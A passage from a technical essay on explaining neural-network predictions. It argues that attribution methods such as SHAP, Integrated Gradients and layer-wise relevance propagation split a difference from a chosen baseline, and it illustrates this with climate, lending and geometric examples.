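None of these calculations explains f(x′). Occlusion subtracts a score computed with the remaining features at their actual values, while Integrated Gradients and Shapley values start from the baseline's score and account for the difference between it and f(x). Recent papers still define the task this way. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) defines the goal of attribution as scoring each feature's contribution to f(x) − f(x′), and *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) subtracts the average prediction when defining the value of a set of features.

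The unexplained part is easiest to see in SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), Lundberg and Lee write the prediction as

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

φ₀ is the base value, the model's average prediction when nothing is known about the input, and it does not belong to any feature. The feature scores therefore explain the difference between φ₀ and f(x), not all of f(x).

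Take the linear model from the first section, f = 2 + 3a + 0.5b, at a = 0.1 and b = 8. Its score is 6.3. Suppose that a averages 1 and b averages 4 in the data. The average prediction is then 2 + 3 + 2 = 7, and SHAP gives a score of 3 × (0.1 − 1) = −2.7 to a and 0.5 × (8 − 4) = 2 to b. These explain why the prediction is 0.7 below average. The 7 itself gets no explanation, although it is larger than the prediction. (Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models gives the base value as the model's constant, here 2. That only works if the weighted averages of the features cancel out. With these numbers it would give a total of 1.3 instead of 6.3.)

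Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that scores near zero, like the root points in the first section, to get rid of this leftover. They then read the attributions as shares of the output itself. In their chemistry example, a network predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, and they write that pairs of bonded atoms contribute 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs contribute −3%. They justify these percentages by stating that the attributions add up to the final score, but under their theorem the attributions add up to the difference between the final score and the baseline score. This difference is nearly the same as the final score if the baseline, a blanked-out molecule, scores close to zero.

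As with root points, the choice among these baselines still matters. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that one could take a photograph of a microscope, alter it imperceptibly until its score for "elephant" is zero, and use it as the baseline for a picture of an elephant. The attributions would add up to the picture's full "elephant" score, but they would partly reflect the peculiarities of the altered photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore also require that the baseline contain no signal.

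### What counts as an absent feature

For image networks, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the input without a signal. This is intuitive, since a black picture shows no objects, but it has a drawback. Sturmfels and colleagues show with a photograph of a killer whale that the black parts of the whale get no credit for the network's correct answer.

The formula always gives a black pixel an attribution of 0 when the baseline is black. The pixel has the same value in the photograph and in the baseline, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ is 0, and the product is 0 whatever the slopes are. Occlusion and Shapley values also give it 0, because replacing black with black changes nothing. With a white baseline, white objects would have the same problem.

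The same thing happens in medicine. Sturmfels and colleagues imagine a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A patient with a level of 0 would be in mortal danger, but against a baseline of all zeros, blood sugar gets no share of the predicted risk. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) include a similar case, with a heart rate of 0, in *XAI-Units*, a set of tests for attribution methods. They argue that the feature should ideally get a non-zero attribution. That is reasonable if a doctor wants to know why this patient is at greater risk than a healthy one. An attribution of zero is correct if the comparison is with another patient whose heart has stopped, but no doctor would choose that comparison.

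Sturmfels and colleagues go through several alternatives for images:

| Baseline | Comparison it makes | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Black image | With no light at all | Black pixels get nothing |
| The most distant image | With each pixel at the extreme furthest from its actual value | The baseline still contains a lot of information about the photograph |
| Blurred copy | With the same scene without fine detail | Pixels similar to their neighbours get little |
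| Random noise | With arbitrary pixel values | Some pixels match by chance, so one needs to average over many draws |
| Photographs from the training data | With what the network usually sees | Many comparisons, and slow to compute |

A mean baseline replaces each feature with its average and is common for tabular data. It highlights the features whose difference from the average affects the prediction. However, the average may not describe any real case. For example, if home ownership is coded as 0 or 1 and half of a bank's customers own a house, the baseline value is 0.5.

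Sampling baselines from the data avoids that oddity, but mixing two inputs can still produce an unnatural one. Integrated Gradients between two photographs passes through images that look like double exposures. Shapley values use images that take some pixels from one photograph and the rest from the other. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such combinations, which may be unlike anything in the training data, distort Shapley values. Sturmfels and colleagues observe that the blended images of Integrated Gradients do not come from the training data either. If a network gives strange scores to such images, some of the difference that these methods divide up reflects how poorly it handles them. Simple occlusion has the same problem, since few photographs of cars contain a grey square where a wheel should be.

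Sturmfels and colleagues do not name a best baseline. One obstacle is that tests that rank baselines by deleting pixels also need something to replace the pixels with. A more basic reason to doubt that a best baseline exists is that two people can want to compare the same input with different things.

### One temperature map, four comparisons

The clearest example comes from climate science. In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) explained the same network output four times, each time with a different baseline.

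Mamalakis and colleagues used 80 simulations from the same climate model, covering 1850 to 2100 under a scenario of future emissions. The simulations share the same external influences, such as greenhouse gases and volcanic eruptions, but differ in natural fluctuations such as El Niño. Averaging over all 80 removes most of the fluctuations and leaves the warming that the external influences cause. The network received only one simulation's temperature map for a given year, with 10,512 grid points, and estimated the global mean temperature averaged over all 80 simulations for that year. Doing this well required separating the warming from the fluctuations. They trained a small network, with two hidden layers of eight and five neurons, on 70 simulations and tested it on the other ten, where its average error was about 0.068°C.

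They then gave the network the map for 2022 from the eightieth simulation. Its output was 15.4°C, almost exactly the correct value. They explained this output with Integrated Gradients and with Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks.

| Baseline map | Network's output for it | Difference to divide | Regions that stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C everywhere | about 0°C | 15.4°C | The zone from 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
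| Mean of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North and South America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Mean of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

The Himalayas are among the most important regions when the baseline is the nineteenth century, but not when it is zero. Much of the deep tropics is among the most important only when the baseline is zero. Someone who saw only the zero-baseline heatmap could easily conclude that the network hardly uses the Himalayas to detect global warming.

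Mamalakis and colleagues interpret the zero-baseline map as a sign that the network has learned that the Earth can't be at 0°C because of the heat stored in the tropics and subtropics. This is their least convincing interpretation. They describe the task as close to linear, and warm regions are far from 0°C, so these regions tend to get large contributions even if the network has learned nothing special about them. The choice of zero is also arbitrary, since a zero baseline in Fahrenheit would be a world at about −18°C. The network had also never seen a map with the same temperature everywhere, so its output for that map is an extrapolation.

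The comparisons with real periods are more informative, especially alongside maps of how much each region's temperature differs from the baseline. A low contribution suggests that the network makes little use of a region only if the temperature there changed. The high latitudes warmed a great deal between 1850–1880 and 2022, yet their contribution was negligible, which suggests that the network makes little use of them. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there fluctuate too much to be a reliable guide. Similarly, the 2025 map contains a strong El Niño-type pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific that the 2022 map does not, and neither method highlighted it. This suggests that the network had learned to ignore such fluctuations, as the task required.

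The two methods gave almost identical heatmaps whenever they shared a baseline, so in this study the choice of baseline mattered much more than the choice of method. This may not hold elsewhere, since Mamalakis and colleagues attribute the agreement to the simple network and the nearly linear task, and the min(a, b) example shows that the methods can easily disagree. But in this study, a researcher who compared Integrated Gradients with one baseline to Deep SHAP with another would have found large disagreements and might have attributed them to the methods. Mamalakis and colleagues add that geoscience papers using these methods typically did not discuss the baseline.

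### Comparing with a group

In a bank or a school, the natural comparison is often with a group of cases. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, give the example of software that grades a student's work B+. To explain the grade, they suggest comparing the work with submissions that got an A−, the next grade up, instead of with all submissions.

One test of this used a model that predicts whether a borrower will default. The model gave a high-income applicant a score of 0.28, too high for acceptance under a rule that accepted 15% of applications. Relative to all applications, whose average score was 0.14, the applicant's income, credit score and ratio of debt to income each contributed 0.00. Relative to the accepted applications, which averaged 0.05, they contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts contributed the most in both comparisons, with 0.10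 and 0.11. An applicant who saw only the comparison with all applications would conclude that the debt ratio had nothing to do with the rejection. Most of those applications were also rejected, so they are a poor baseline for someone who wants to know what separates them from the people who got a loan.

Merrick and Taly show that, for several common versions of SHAP, comparing an input with a group is the same as comparing it with each member and averaging the results. The average can hide large contributions that cancel out. Another of their models predicted 210 bicycle rentals for a certain hour. Averaged over the data, the temperature contributed 47 rentals and the hour of the day only 3. Yet the hour was the largest contributor in over 60% of the individual comparisons, positive in some and negative in others. The feature contributions add up to about 60, which leaves roughly 150 of the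 210 rentals in the unexplained base value.

Small samples also make the estimate less precise. With 100 randomly chosen comparison cases, the hour's estimated contribution was −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. The interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1 with the full test set.

Comparison groups can also produce misleading explanations when they contain unrealistic cases. One older method draws the comparison values uniformly from each feature's range. Merrick and Taly used it to explain a model's prediction of whether one person earned more than $50,000 a year, and capital gains received nearly all of the attribution. That person had no capital gains, like over 90% of the people in the data. But a random number from a wide range is almost never zero, so the method compared this person with a group in which nearly everyone had made money on investments.

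**Values for the absent features.** Even with an agreed group, one has to decide what values the absent features take. Merrick and Taly illustrate this with a model for hiring movers that looks only at whether an applicant is male. It gives men a score of 1 and women a score of 0. In their data, 90% of the applicants are men, so the average score is 0.9, and every good lifter happens to be a man. A man who is a good lifter scores 0.1 above average, and only his sex can have caused this difference.

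A common version of SHAP draws the missing features independently of the known ones, and gives the full 0.1 to the man's sex. The version that Lundberg and Lee define uses the average prediction for applicants who share the known features. Someone who knows only that the applicant is a good lifter can infer that he is a man and that the model will score him 1. So lifting gets half the credit, 0.05, although the model doesn't use it. Merrick and Taly object that this hides the model's bias, and for a discrimination audit that objection is decisive. But the 0.05 does measure how informative the feature is for a person trying to guess the model's output.

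This also somewhat weakens a common reason for trusting SHAP, which is Lundberg and Lee's proof that only Shapley values satisfy three attractive properties. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) reply that there are many ways to apply Shapley values to a model, with very different results, which makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". That is slightly too harsh, because the theorem does determine how to divide the credit once v(S) is given. But it doesn't determine which v(S) to use, and the mover's lifting skill gets 0.05 or 0 depending on that choice.

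### Stating the comparison

Merrick and Taly conclude that the person who wants the explanation should consciously choose the comparison, rather than leave it as a technical setting inside the method. They cite research in psychology finding that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a normal one. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) draws on similar research and considers several ways to read Shapley values as contrasts. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on the psychology. The attributions add up to a difference, so nobody can interpret them without knowing what the prediction is being compared with.

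Letzgus and colleagues make the same case for models that predict quantities. Attributions for these models are in units such as dollars or degrees, and people may use them as actual amounts, for instance to see how much each bidder added to an auction price. In the paper's example, two people bid 1,100 and 900, and the item sells for the higher bid. Both bidders contribute roughly equally to the price relative to 0, but only the higher bidder contributes relative to the seller's base price of 1,000, because the other bid was below it.

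Shapley values partly confirm what Letzgus and colleagues say. With a baseline of no bids, the higher bidder gets 650 and the lower bidder 450. (Integrated Gradients would give all 1,100 to the higher bidder, because that bid is the larger one all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual bids.) If both baseline bids are 1,000, the higher bidder gets 100 and the lower bidder 0, as Letzgus and colleagues say. But if the baseline bids are 0 from the higher bidder and 1,000 from the lower one, the baseline price is still 1,000, yet the higher bidder gets 150 and the lower bidder −50. An explanation relative to a price of 1,000 therefore has to specify which bids would have led to that price. Letzgus and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest averaging over several such inputs, or altering the function so that the original baseline still works.

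It is disputed how far this advice extends to classifiers. Mamalakis and colleagues think a single uninformative baseline should be enough for them, because the classes already provide the comparison. The loan example counts against this, because its model has only two classes, default and no default, and the debt ratio's contribution still changed from 0.00 to 0.03 when the comparison group changed from all applications to the accepted ones.

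Sarpong and Commey turn the demand for openness into a standard for published work. They identify five choices that can determine an attribution:

- the value function, which specifies what it means for a feature to be absent
- the reference, which is the baseline or group of baselines
- the path from the reference to the input
- the perturbation distribution, which specifies the altered inputs that a method tries out
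- the conservation rule, which governs what a method passes back through the layers of a network

The important choices depend on the method. They are the reference and the path for Integrated Gradients, the value function and the reference for SHAP, and the replacement values for occlusion. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution is free of such assumptions, so a paper that shows a heatmap or a ranking should also state the assumptions behind it, including any that the user did not make deliberately. For example, layer-wise relevance propagation in its usual form has a built-in baseline of zero.

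For the temperature network, a short caption could meet this standard: "The network estimates 15.4°C from the 2022 map and 14.1°C from the mean map for 1850–1880 in the same simulation. The colours show how Integrated Gradients, along a straight line, divides the 1.3°C difference among the grid points." A reader would then know that the heatmap concerns warming since the nineteenth century and leaves the other 14.1°C unexplained.

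## Whether the full value of a prediction can be divided among its features

The caption for the temperature network leaves 14.1 of the 15.4 degrees unexplained. The inventors of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) wanted an explanation with no such remainder. Samek and colleagues describe the aim as redistributing the value of the function over its inputs. The feature scores, which they call relevances, have to add up to the whole output:

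Σᵢ Rᵢ = f(x)

This property is called conservation. Completeness only requires the sum to reach f(x) − f(x′).

Conservation, the requirement that the shares add up to the score, is easy to satisfy. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that one could give every pixel an equal share of the score, or give the entire score to the first pixel. Both heatmaps satisfy conservation for every image, but neither reveals anything about the network. Any meaning the shares have must therefore come from the procedure that produced them.

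### Root points

One such procedure is Taylor decomposition. Like the gradient, it approximates the score by a straight line, but it takes the slopes at a root point x̃, where the score is zero, instead of at the actual input:

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x̃) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) + ε

In *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018) split f(x) into three parts. The first is the score of the reference point. The second is a sum with one term for each feature, and these terms become the relevances. The third is the remainder ε, which contains whatever the linear approximation misses, including the joint effects of several features. Kauffmann and colleagues choose the function and the reference point so that the first part is zero and the remainder is small. The relevances then add up to roughly f(x).

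Montavon and colleagues illustrate a good root point with a photograph of a building among trees. The root is the same photograph with the building blurred until the score for "building" is zero. The two pictures differ only in the building, so the trees and the sky get no relevance.

A small model shows how much depends on this choice. The bicycle model in the previous section needed only one wheel. Here is a stricter one that needs both:

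f = max(0, a + b − 1)

If both wheels are fully visible, a = 1, b = 1 and the score f is 1. With only one wheel, the score is 0. The score starts to rise from zero at the line a + b = 1, and just above that line its slopes in a and b are both 1. A wheel's relevance is therefore how much more visible it is in the actual picture than in the root picture.

| Root point | What it shows | Front wheel (a) | Rear wheel (b) | Total |
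|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | Both wheels, half visible | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | Only the front wheel | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | Only the rear wheel | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As with the linear model's root points, each row divides the full score but compares the picture with a different one. An empty picture, (0, 0), also scores 0, but the slopes there are 0, so both wheels would get nothing and the whole score would go to the remainder.

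The nearest root point, here (0.5, 0.5), changes the picture as little as possible, but in a large image network it may be useless. *Toward Interpretable Machine Learning* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) shows a reference image that looks the same as the original but produces a dramatically different output. Comparing the two images explains the effect of an adversarial perturbation rather than the effect of the bicycle, which is in both images. Kauffmann and colleagues add that the nearest root can jump when the input changes slightly, so two almost identical inputs with almost identical scores may get different explanations.

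### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP avoids the search for a root image by working through the network one layer at a time. A forward pass computes the score. A backward pass then hands the score down from each neuron to the neurons that fed it, until it reaches the pixels. The basic rule is

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ ] · Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the output of neuron j in the lower layer, and wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k in the layer above. The product aⱼwⱼₖ is what j sent to k during the forward pass, and the sum in the denominator is everything that k received. Neuron k therefore divides its relevance Rₖ among the lower neurons in proportion to what each sent it. Samek and colleagues compare this with Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, under which the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out.

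Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 2 and receives 6, 2 and −6 from three inputs. The basic rule assigns these inputs relevance shares of 6, 2 and −6. The shares add up to 2, but two of them are three times the size of the total. If the positive and negative inputs almost cancelled out, the denominator in the rule would be close to zero and the shares could become very large.

One remedy is to add a constant to the denominator, which makes some relevance disappear at every neuron. Another is the alpha-beta rule, which divides α times the relevance among the positive inputs and −β times the relevance among the negative ones, where α − β = 1.

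| Rule | Input that sent 6 | Input that sent 2 | Input that sent −6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | 2 | −6 | 2 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| α = 1, β = 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

Conservation can't determine whether the input on the right is strong evidence against the class, weak evidence against it, or no evidence at all. Samek and colleagues (2016) recommend α = 2 and β = 1 because these values produce "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps", but a heatmap's appearance doesn't show that its shares are right.

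Samek and colleagues did not always insist on conservation. One of the settings they tried in 2015 adds 100 to the denominator of the relevance propagation rule. At that setting, a neuron whose inputs add up to 2 passes on 2/102 of its relevance, or about 2%. They accept this loss for numerical stability. In their deletion test, the version with the added constant did slightly better than the alpha-beta rule, so a heatmap apparently doesn't have to add up to the score to be useful.

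### A reference for every neuron

Montavon and colleagues thought the choice of LRP rules had been mainly heuristic and looked for a justification. Their method, deep Taylor decomposition, treats each neuron as a small function with its own root point. Finding a root is easy for a single neuron, and different ways of choosing it produce different LRP rules.

A neuron that computes max(0, 3a + b − 1) outputs 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 at a = 1 and b = 3. The nearest root, where the output reaches zero, is a = −0.5, b = 2.5. Measured from this root, a contributes 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 and b contributes 0.5. Lowering both inputs in proportion instead leads to a root at a = 1/6, b = 0.5, and each input then contributes 2.5.

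As in the linear model from the first section, the nearest root splits the total in proportion to the squared slopes, here 9 to 1. Across a whole network, the result still differs from squared sensitivity because LRP weights each neuron by the relevance it received from the layer above.

The nearest root may also contain values that a pixel's brightness cannot take, such as −0.5. For pixels with a fixed range, Montavon and colleagues look for the root on the line between the actual image and an extreme one, in which pixels with positive weights are as dark as possible and pixels with negative weights are as bright as possible. The extreme image is a baseline that the user never sees, and each neuron in the first layer has its own.

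Some neurons have no root to compare with because their output is never zero. For example, if a and b can't be negative, max(0, a + b + 1) is always at least 1. Montavon and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring every bias, the constant inside a neuron, to be zero or negative. An all-zero input then always produces an output of zero.

The researchers tested this on pairs of handwritten digits. They trained a network to output 100 if one of the digits was between 0 and 3, and 0 if neither was, keeping its biases at or below zero throughout training. The relevances from the deep Taylor rules added up to the network's output, as the theory predicts. A plain Taylor decomposition of the whole network left a large part of the output unaccounted for, even though the researchers accepted reference images that scored up to a tenth of the original. This experiment is the best case for explaining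 a value, because the training gave an output of zero a clear meaning, which is that neither digit is between 0 and 3. In most networks, zero isn't guaranteed to have such a clear meaning.

### Whether zero is a special reference

The inventors of LRP have a reasonable defence of using zero as the reference. In a model with two classes, a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 50%, so decomposing the score explains why the model favoured one class over the other. The reference also comes from the model, so the user doesn't have to choose between black, grey and blurred images.

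Even with two classes, 50% may be the wrong comparison. Suppose a model gives a patient a 10% chance of having a disease that affects 1% of patients. The logit is about −2.2, and decomposing it explains why the disease is less likely than not. But the doctor probably wants to know why this patient's risk is ten times the average, which means explaining the difference of 2.4 between −2.2 and −4.6, the logit for 1%.

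The defence is much weaker when there are more than two classes. Samek and colleagues concede in their 2015 paper that LRP was originally meant for two-class models in which an output of zero means maximal uncertainty. The networks they tested had been trained only to give the correct class the highest score, and they expected maximal uncertainty to lie at some positive value. They left the networks unchanged, partly to see how well LRP would work on them, and noted that this put LRP at a slight disadvantage.

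Adding 10 to the score of every class doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so they don't determine where zero lies on the score scale. Yet layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) would have 10 more points to distribute among the features for the same prediction.

Kauffmann and colleagues had a related problem with a model that detects unusual data. Its raw output showed which of two cases was more unusual, but not how unusual either was in absolute terms. Before explaining anything, they converted the output into a measure with a minimum of zero that keeps growing as a case moves away from normal data. This sensible approach shows that someone has to decide what zero means before explaining a value.

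**Many references instead of one.** The other defence is that LRP never compares the photograph with a particular alternative, which is true. Because LRP doesn't feed the network any grey patches or double exposures, the network's reactions to such unusual images can't distort the result.

But each neuron still has a reference, and in one important case these references merge into a single input. This happens in a network without biases whose neurons output either zero or the sum of their weighted inputs, whichever is larger. Halving every input to such a network halves the score, and an all-zero input scores 0. Samek and colleagues prove in their 2020 review that the basic LRP rule then gives each feature its value times its slope, and that this equals a Taylor decomposition at a copy of the input scaled down almost to zero. Since f(0) = 0, the full score f(x) equals the difference f(x)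 − f(0), so LRP explains both.

Higgs and colleagues classify LRP as an attribution method with an implicit baseline. In their experiment with the Lorenz system, two LRP rules correlated at 0.95 with the product of value and slope. The correlation was 0.68 for the rule with α = 1 and β = 0, which ignores negative inputs.

In the same experiment, the methods fell into three groups: slopes, LRP with value times slope, and Integrated Gradients with Shapley values. This grouping shows that the formulas give different results, but it doesn't establish a separate kind of explanation for values, because the last two groups could both be explaining differences. LRP measured from an all-zero state, which the Lorenz system never visits, while Integrated Gradients and Shapley values measured from the average state. Some of the gap between those two groups could come from the different references.

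### What the biases contribute

A linear model has one constant that belongs to no feature. A neural network has a bias in every neuron, and it is much harder to keep them out of the explanation. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, give them a line of their own. For networks built from neurons of the form max(0, …), they prove that

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σₖ bₖ · ∂f/∂bₖ

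The left-hand sum adds up each feature times its slope, and the other sum adds up each bias times the slope of the score with respect to that bias. In the strict bicycle model, the two wheels get 1 each and the bias gets −1, for a total of 1.

To make the two wheels alone add up to the score of 1, a method has to divide the bias of −1 between them. The LRP formula from 2015 does this by leaving the bias out of the denominator, so each wheel gets 1/2. The formula in the 2020 review includes the bias in the denominator. Applied without any preference for positive weights, it gives each wheel 1/(1 + 1 − 1) = 1, and the wheels add up to 2. Samek and colleagues state there that relevance is conserved "in absence of bias terms". So in a network with biases, whether the features account for the whole score depends on how the formula treats the bias.

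Srinivas and Fleuret also consider the one-feature example of saturation that Sundararajan and colleagues used against gradients, 1 − max(0, 1 − x). At x = 2 the slope is 0, so their method attributes nothing to the feature and the entire output of 1 to the constant 1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 attributes the entire output to the feature. Srinivas and Fleuret prefer their own answer because it doesn't depend on a choice of baseline.

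That advantage is limited because multiplying a feature's value by its slope uses the zero of the feature's scale as a baseline. Suppose a model's score is 0.1 times the temperature in degrees Celsius. At 20°C, the temperature contributes 2 and the bias contributes 0. If the model instead uses kelvins and makes the same predictions, the temperature contributes 29.3 and the bias −27.3, even though the actual temperature and the score are unchanged.

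Biases matter in practice too. Many networks standardise the signals between layers using running averages, which act as hidden biases. Srinivas and Fleuret found that these are often much larger than the explicit biases. An image network applies each filter at many positions, so its bias terms also have positions and can be drawn as maps. Srinivas and Fleuret's heatmap, FullGrad, combines these maps with the input terms. But it first takes absolute values and rescales each map, so the heatmap's values no longer add up to f(x), although the terms in the underlying equation do.

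Srinivas and Fleuret also prove, more generally, that no heatmap can meet two demands for every piecewise-linear network. The first is that someone who knows the input can recover the network's score from the heatmap. The second is that the heatmap stays the same while the input remains in a region where the network is one linear function. A linear model with two features illustrates the problem, because it has two weights and a constant, but a heatmap has only two numbers to hold all three.

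Srinivas and Fleuret's example is a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (2.5, 3.5) at the point (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at the point (4, 4). The feature ranked first changes from x₂ to x₁, although the slopes for x₁ and x₂ are 3 and 1 at both points. They call the result at (1.5, 1.5) counter-intuitive, but it is so only if one expects the larger slope to mean the larger contribution. Most of the straight path from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5) runs through the region where x₂ has the larger slope, so x₂ accounts for more of the difference.

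### The area of a field

Even when zero has an obvious meaning and there is no constant, the value can't always be divided among the features. For example, a field that is 3 metres wide and 5 metres long has an area of 15 square metres. The area would be zero if either the width or the length were zero, so no part of the 15 square metres comes from one dimension alone.

The difference in area between two fields is easier to explain than the area of one field. A field 3 metres wide and 5 metres long has 9 square metres more than a field 2 metres wide and 3 metres long. Changing only the width from 2 to 3 metres adds 3 square metres, and changing only the length from 3 to 5 metres adds 4. The remaining 2 appear only when both change, so they belong to the interaction between width and length.

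| Compared with | Width alone | Length alone | Interaction | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 by 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 by 3 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 0 by 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Shapley values split each interaction evenly. For the difference of 9, they assign 4 to the width and 5 to the length, which is informative because the length changed more. From the zero baseline, they assign 7.5 to each, but they would do the same for any rectangle with the same area, such as a field of 1 by 15. These values add up to the full area but contain no information about the field's shape.

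Taylor decomposition doesn't settle how to divide the full value of a prediction among its features, because the division depends on which root point (an input where the model's output is zero) is chosen. Suppose a model computes the area of a field that is 3 metres wide and 5 metres long. If the root point is a field 0 metres wide and 5 metres long, the width is credited with all 15 square metres. If the root point is instead 3 metres wide and 0 metres long, the length is credited with all 15.

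Biologists know this problem from disputes about genes and environment. According to *Diversity and its causes*, Richard Lewontin first attacked Arthur Jensen's claim that genes caused the difference in IQ between black and white people. In 1974, he made a more general argument about what one can infer about causes from a division of variance. *Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity* connects Lewontin's later work with the view that one cannot truly divide the variation in an organism's traits among different causes. In 1988, the philosopher Elliott Sober asked when it makes sense to say how much each of several causes contributed to an effect.

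The same is true of a single plant as of the field. A plant can't exist without both genes and an environment, so it is meaningless to say that 60% of its height comes from its genes. The features in a neural network interact too, because the network multiplies and thresholds its inputs in many places. In the strict bicycle model, for example, neither wheel adds to the score without the other.

A grocery bill can be fully divided among its items because the prices add up and an empty basket costs nothing. If two kilos of apples at $3 a kilo and one kilo of cheese at $10 cost $16, then $6 of that is for the apples. Higgs and colleagues describe a benchmark by Mamalakis and colleagues that has the same additive form. Its output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, so the researchers knew every input's true contribution in advance.

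The $6 that apples add to a bill is also a difference, between that bill and one without apples. Explaining a value is a special case of explaining a difference, in which everyone agrees on the comparison, so nobody has to state it. The inventors of LRP were right that a slope doesn't account for a score. But LRP is also a baseline attribution method, and it is well justified only when zero is a meaningful baseline and the features don't interact much.

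### Shares of variance

One can also divide up the variation across many inputs. Sobol indices do this for a model's output. Suppose the features vary independently of each other over some population of inputs X. The first-order index of feature i is

Sᵢ = Var( E[ f(X) | Xᵢ ] ) / Var( f(X) )

The first-order Sobol index of feature i is the share of the score's variance that comes from that feature alone. We compute it by grouping the inputs by their value of feature i, averaging the score in each group, and dividing the variance of these averages by the total variance. Interactions have their own indices, and all the indices add up to 1.

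Four hypothetical fields have widths of 2 or 3 and lengths of 3 or 5, in every combination. Their areas are 6, 10, 9 and 15, with a mean of 10 and a variance of 10.5. The average area is 8 for the narrow fields and 12 for the wide ones. These averages have a variance of 4, so the width's index is 4/10.5, or 38%. The table compares this population with another that also contains the 3 by 5 field.

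| Population of fields | Width | Length | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widths 2 or 3, lengths 3 or 5 | 38% | 60% | 2% |
| Widths 1 or 3, lengths 4 or 5 | 94% | 5% | 1% |

The length matters most in one population and the width in the other, even though the formula for the area and the field of 3 by 5 are the same in both. Lewontin made this point about heritability. *Diversity and its causes* quotes him as writing that the division of variance depends on the "actual distribution of genotypes and environments" in the population sampled. Every member of a population gets the same indices, so the 38% is no more informative about the field of 3 by 5 than about the field of 2 by 3.

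Sobol indices are still useful for explaining differences between outputs. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* gives the example of cholesterol. Knowing how cholesterol blocks arteries reveals little about how large a risk it poses for heart disease compared with other factors. To learn that, one has to study how people differ. Similarly, a bank can use Sobol indices to find which features drive the differences between its applicants' scores, but a rejected applicant who wants to know what produced one particular score needs a different calculation.

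*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) adapts the indices to a single image by making many altered copies of it. The method lays a grid over the image, for instance 11 by 11 cells, and fades each cell by a random amount towards a plain colour such as black. It then runs the network on the copies and calculates how much of the variance in the scores comes from each cell. With 121 cells and the default settings in the paper's sample code, this takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 runs.

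A total index adds a cell's interactions with other cells to its first-order index. In a photograph of a lynx, comparing the two indices showed that the tips of the ears were important only when an eye was also visible. Occluding one region at a time can miss this kind of dependence.

The indices now concern one photograph, but they explain why the scores of its faded copies differ from each other. Adding 100 to every score would raise f(x) by 100 and leave all the indices unchanged, so they can't be shares of f(x). They also can't be shares of the difference between the photograph's score and a black image's score, because variance is never negative, so a cell that lowers the score when it is visible gets a positive index, just like one that raises it. Fel and colleagues accurately define the index as a contribution "in terms of fluctuation", and that fluctuation depends on how they chose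 to fade the picture.

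## More likely than which alternative

In an earlier example, covering a wheel with a grey patch lowered the score for "car" by 2 points. Trucks also have wheels, so the patch might lower the score for "truck" by 2 points as well. The probability of "car" relative to "truck" would then be about the same as before. The methods so far compare one input with another, but "more likely" also requires comparing outputs, because a class can gain probability only if other classes lose it.

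### Scores, probabilities and odds

Suppose a network has three classes and gives a photograph a logit of 5 for "car", 4 for "truck" and 0 for "cat". The softmax turns these into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(f_c) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Here f_c is the logit of class c, and the sum runs over all classes. The exponentials are 148.4, 54.6 and 1, which add to 204, so p(car) = 148.4 / 204 = 0.727. "Truck" gets 0.268 and "cat" 0.005.

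The odds of a class are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, here 0.727 / 0.273, or about 2.7 to 1. The logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is 0.98. One can also compare a class with a single rival by dividing its probability by the rival's. The sum then cancels out, so the log-odds of "car" against "truck" are the difference between their logits, 5 − 4 = 1. A logit is itself the log-odds in a two-class model with a single output, such as the disease model in the previous section, but not in a model where every class has its own logit.

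The table follows three imaginary changes to the photograph.

| Change | Logits of car, truck, cat | p(car) | Log-odds, car against truck | Log-odds, car against cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 4, 0 | 0.727 | 1 | 5 |
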